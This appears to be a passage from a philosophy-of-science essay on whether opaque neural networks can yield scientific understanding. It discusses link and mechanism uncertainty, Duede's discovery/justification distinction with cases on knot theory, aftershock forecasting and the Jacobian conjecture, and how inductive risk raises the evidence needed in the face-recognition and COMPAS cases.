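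As a partial remedy, he proposes building knowledge of the target into a network's design. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is designed to push its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality. Under this rule, the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Such constraints give scientists some reason to think the network has learned real structure, even if they cannot read what it has learned. That reason is provisional, and the constraint does not by itself identify a cause. Deep Patient has less of this support. Its designers used medical knowledge to choose the records and diseases, but its layers contain no comparable constraint from medicine.

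### Mechanism uncertainty

Jensen (2026) challenges Sullivan's term most directly in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, arguing that machine learning models are better compared to phenomenological models than to toy models. A phenomenological model describes observed regularities without explaining what produces them. Kepler's laws, for example, describe the orbits of the planets without referring to gravity. In Jensen's view, machine learning models are likewise grounded in empirical evidence, but uncertainty about the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies they identify prevents a deeper understanding. She calls this mechanism uncertainty.

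Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also liken machine learning models to phenomenological ones, and argue that people build them mostly without regard to the theories of the relevant science. The comparison also captures a difference between networks and Schelling's model. Schelling had a mechanism but lacked evidence that it operated in actual cities, whereas the designers of a network may have abundant data showing that two things go together but no mechanism to connect them.

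More data of the same kind may not reveal which mechanism is at work. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that in many of the settings where machine learning does best, incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same observed relationships. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism. Looking inside the network may not help either, because a network trained only on those relationships has received no information that distinguishes the mechanisms. Here Jensen's diagnosis and Sullivan's both give scientists a reason to seek evidence beyond the model's predictions.

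Mechanism uncertainty is better understood as one kind of link uncertainty than as a replacement for it, and for many networks it is probably the most important kind. Sullivan's original wording covers causes as well as dependencies, and in her reply to Shech and Tamir she wrote that networks suggest causal hypotheses, which further research has to justify. Someone who knows that two things go together but not why therefore still faces link uncertainty in her sense, at least if they want a causal explanation.

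Jensen's description fits diabetes with complications well, because the network predicts it accurately and nobody knows how far the prediction depends on the disease and how far on doctors' suspicions. It does not fit uncomplicated diabetes, where the network scored below 0.6 and so had hardly found a dependency whose mechanism could be in doubt. Doctors already know why blood sugar readings reveal diabetes, but the network lacked those readings, which makes this a representational failure of the sort Shech and Tamir describe.

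Jensen's term makes a distinction that Sullivan's scale from weak to strong links tends to blur. The evidence behind the skin cancer network, her best case, helps doctors explain why a mole needs a biopsy, but it does not explain why the mole became cancerous. A doctor could be certain of the first while knowing little about the second.

Jensen also argues that Sullivan overstates how much machine learning models contribute to explanation, including how-possibly explanation. This objection applies even if mechanism uncertainty is a kind of link uncertainty. For Sullivan, an account is a how-possibly explanation if it identifies possible causes or dependencies, so a correlation in Deep Patient's records can qualify. Räz and Beisbart require a possible cause, so they think the correlation does not qualify. On this stricter standard, the network has found something for doctors to explain, but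 there is no how-possibly explanation until someone proposes a mechanism.

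## How the use of a model changes what must be known about it

Researchers can use an unexplained correlation to decide what to investigate. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists can use completely opaque networks this way without weakening their results. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a claim, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting it. A hypothesis could come from a dream, as long as scientists have separate evidence for it.

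Duede agrees that opacity is a problem when scientists offer a network's output as a finding, as he thinks they do with predicted protein structures. Their justification for accepting the output then depends partly on how the network works, which they cannot evaluate. A good score on test data offers some support, but he holds that most disciplines demand more. But if the output only suggests a hypothesis, a good score is enough, because the researchers need only a reason to pursue it.

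### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature, and others are geometric. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) wanted to find a connection between the two kinds, and proceeded as follows:

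1. They computed the signature and a set of geometric invariants for 2.7 million knots, and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry.
2. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, which suggested that a connection existed.
3. They measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input. Three numbers stood out: the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ.
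4. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope.
5. They conjectured a limit on the difference between the slope and twice the signature. They then generated about 36,000 knots of a kind that might break the limit, found counterexamples and revised the conjecture.

Finally, they proved the revised version. For some constant c, every knot K of the type they studied satisfies

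|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³,

where σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two more geometric invariants, the volume and the injectivity radius. The proof does not depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem.

Later work supports Duede on this point. *KAN* (2024) describes a much smaller and more readable network that predicted the signature with 81.6% accuracy. This network relied mostly on the real part of μ, whereas the original had relied mostly on the imaginary part. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't depend on how the inputs were ranked.

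Duede argues that the third step did not make the network less opaque, because the method only ranked the inputs, which people could already read. Duede adds that the team could have found the important inputs by trying different combinations. The computer scientist Ernest Davis goes further in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) and argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. The slope alone predicts the signature with 78% accuracy, so a network with about 200,000 parameters found a simple relationship among four numbers.

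Davis is more impressed by a second result from the same project, which Duede does not use. It concerned a conjecture that certain polynomials can be computed from graphs, some of which have 362,880 nodes. The researchers analyzed a trained network and unexpectedly found that one type of edge in the graphs was especially important. They used this finding to formulate and prove a conjecture. The proof again does not depend on the network, but Duede's reply about trying combinations is less convincing for graphs of this size. Reducing a network's opacity can help mathematicians discover a theorem, even though opacity may be irrelevant to justifying it.

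### Where aftershocks occur

Duede's other case is about predicting where aftershocks occur. Seismologists have well-established laws for how large aftershocks get and how quickly they die down, but find it harder to explain their locations. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues divided the areas around 199 large earthquakes into cells 5 kilometers to a side. For each cell, they gave a network the stress changes the earthquake had caused, and the network estimated the probability of at least one aftershock there within a year.

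They scored the forecasts by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the measure Miotto and colleagues used for Deep Patient. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks above a randomly chosen one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.85, and Coulomb failure stress, the most widely used criterion, scored 0.583.

The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities. Three measures of stress, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. According to Duede, geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant, and the network led researchers to a better theory. The theory is justified by its fit with physics and the data, so he concludes that it doesn't matter whether the network represents the quantities internally.

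In October 2019, *Nature*, which had published the study, also published a reply by the seismologist Arnaud Mignan and his colleague Marco Broccardo, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. They had replaced the network, which had 13,451 parameters, with a single node that had two. In a preprint of the reply, *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (2019), they give its formula as

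p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)),

where p is the probability of an aftershock in a cell, x is one measure of stress, and β₀ and β₁ are fitted to the data. It also scored 0.85. Both models had a precision of 5.4%, which means that only about one in twenty of the cells they flagged had an aftershock. When Mignan and Broccardo used the distance from the fault rupture and the average slip along it instead of stress, the score rose to 0.86.

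They also pointed out that largely the same team had already obtained scores of about 0.85 with the same stress measures in 2017, before the network study. This undermines Duede's use of the case as an example of discovery, because the quantities were not new and researchers did not need a neural network to find them or to match the network's accuracy. Duede does not discuss the reply.

His general principle still holds, because people can test a hypothesis without knowing how the network that suggested it works. But the episode casts doubt on his view that a good score is enough to guide research. The gap between 0.85 and 0.583 seemed to show that the network had found something important, and a comparison with a very simple model would have corrected this impression. The low score for existing theory may also be misleading. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, suggests that Coulomb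 stress would also score about 0.85 if researchers assumed that the main earthquake released all the regional stress, though he calls this speculation.

*Nature* had defended the study on grounds similar to Duede's. A data scientist complained that information from the test data had leaked into the training, but the journal declined to make a correction. According to Towards Data Science's *Stand Up for Best Practices*, *Nature* answered that the researchers were mainly using machine learning to "extract insight into the natural world" rather than worrying about the design of the algorithm. But if insight is the goal, it matters a great deal whether the network gave the team any beyond what they had found in 2017.

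### Knowing that a claim is true and understanding why

Duede's argument is compatible with link uncertainty. In the knot case, the reason to accept the claim came from outside the network, much as Sullivan would expect. The aftershock case illustrates her concern. Because distance predicts aftershocks as well as stress does, accurate forecasts cannot show that the chosen measures of stress explain where aftershocks happen.

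But Duede mainly asks when scientists are justified in accepting a claim, whereas Sullivan asks when they understand why it holds. Justification is only one of Beisbart's conditions for explanatory understanding, so showing that the opacity of networks leaves justification intact is not enough to establish Duede's conclusion that opaque networks can lead to "deeper theoretical understanding". The mathematicians who studied knots gained whatever understanding they have by defining the slope and working out a proof.

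A later paper by Duede and the philosopher Kevin Davey, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), discusses the theorem that four colors are enough to color any map without giving neighboring regions the same color. In 1977, Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took over a month to check. No human can check the whole proof unaided, but Duede and Davey hold that it gave mathematicians mathematical knowledge, because the program carried out steps that the mathematicians understood. In their view, a neural network that classified the cases would not provide such knowledge, even if it had never made an error. An opaque network that wrote out a proof could, provided that a transparent program checked the proof. Duede and Davey accept this even for proofs that nobody could follow, in which case people would know that a theorem was true without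 understanding why.

A recent result in mathematics separates the two in a similar way. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map can undo such a map if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space around each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, shows how quickly one can verify it. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also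 confirmed the result with a proof checker. None of this required knowing how Fable works, as Duede would predict. But Tao writes that the formula on its own looks like a "massive miracle", and a geometric explanation came only later. In his version, on his blog What's new, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, which usually splits into such a pair in three ways, so three points can end up in the same place. Tao still lacks a fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step, which he verified by calculation. Mathematicians gained this understanding by studying the map, not the AI model, which fits Sullivan's view, although she left open whether mathematical facts need an empirical link at all.

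### When mistakes are costly

Duede also counts high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses, among the uses in which opacity matters. Sullivan's refinement of her own thesis, in her paper on inductive risk, centers on the harm that errors can do. She starts from the common view that a model explains something when it captures what would have happened if things had been different. Researchers have to decide how much evidence they need before accepting that such a claim is true of the target. Sullivan argues that the amount needed depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, even if the target and the researchers' interests stay the same.

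The use of a model already affects what must be known about it when its data are chosen. In a study of racial bias in police stops in the United States, the records gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that asking drivers, or having someone else judge their license photographs, might reduce errors. A model based on flawed records could wrongly show no bias and so prevent needed reforms.

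In her main example, Sullivan compares the skin cancer network with the face-recognition network. Doctors already have strong evidence for the kind of visual pattern the skin cancer network relies on. The researchers behind the face-recognition network wanted to show that sexual orientation varies with face shape, as the hormone theory predicts. That claim is scientifically controversial, and accepting it by mistake could be very harmful. People have justified racism, sexism and eugenics with earlier theories that inferred character from faces or skulls, and gay people still face discrimination around the world. Sullivan concludes that the hormone theory needs more evidence than a competing theory without this history.

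She calls this the external opacity problem. The higher the inductive risk, the more evidence people need from outside the model to connect it to its target. The kind of evidence depends on the claim. Establishing a cause requires further empirical studies, but comparing several models may be enough to establish a statistical correlation.

The internal opacity problem is that researchers must also verify what the network itself is doing. Scientists deliberately build dependencies into many traditional models, but they have to extract a neural network's dependencies after training, and they can get them wrong. When inductive risk is higher, researchers need a more detailed and reliable account of the network's inferences. For example, if a dependable interpretability method needs far more computing power than a weaker one, researchers should still use it when the stakes are high. Sullivan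 says that they mainly need functional transparency in Creel's sense. The face-recognition network relied largely on grooming rather than on the dependency the researchers had hoped to find.

In her chapter on values, Sullivan extends the argument to explanations of individual decisions. She compares COMPAS, an opaque model that US courts have used to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, with an imaginary model that estimates cancer risk. Suppose both use zip codes, and one neighborhood has more arrests because of how the police operate and more cancer because of an old toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably offer a patient extra screening because of where they live, but a judge who denies a prisoner parole for that reason has not given an adequate explanation. The prisoner is entitled to an explanation that takes account of fairness and their own circumstances.

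This is a good reason to demand that COMPAS be more transparent, but a weaker reason to qualify Sullivan's original thesis. A prisoner who asks why a judge denied them parole wants to understand a decision that was based partly on the model. The original thesis was about using a model to understand something else, such as why people reoffend. Knowing about the model matters more when the model is part of what someone wants to understand.

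The face-recognition case is a more serious qualification because its target is a phenomenon in the world. Sullivan's original comparison of three equally opaque networks works only if the same degree of opacity is equally harmful in each. If the face-recognition network has to meet a higher standard of transparency, a degree of opacity that is acceptable in the skin cancer network could be an obstacle there.

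The internal problem also limits the Negative Thesis. Sullivan still thinks that the flaws of current interpretability methods do not prevent scientists from understanding some low-stakes phenomena. But she accepts that these flaws can prevent understanding when a model has serious social implications. In those cases, contrary to the Negative Thesis, scientists may need to understand the network better than they now do. Low-risk models also need some verification, so scientists must always know something about the network, and the stakes determine how much.

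One could object that the stakes affect only how cautious people should be, not how much they understand. Two scientists with the same network and the same evidence seem to understand a disease equally well, even if only one of them is about to treat a patient. Sullivan partly answers this by saying that understanding comes in degrees, which depend on how many questions someone can answer about what would have happened if things had been different. Higher stakes raise the threshold at which others should credit that person with full understanding. On this reading, the two scientists can understand the disease equally well while only the one who isn't about to treat a patient passes the threshold.

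How much researchers need to verify a network's inferences also depends on what they do with them. The mathematicians who studied knots could tolerate a doubtful ranking of the inputs because they went on to prove their theorem. The face-recognition researchers offered the network's success as support for the hormone theory, so it mattered which features had produced that success. Examining the network exposed the weakness of this support, but even following every step of the computation would only have shown how the network used features such as makeup and hairstyles, without providing evidence about the effects of hormones in the womb.
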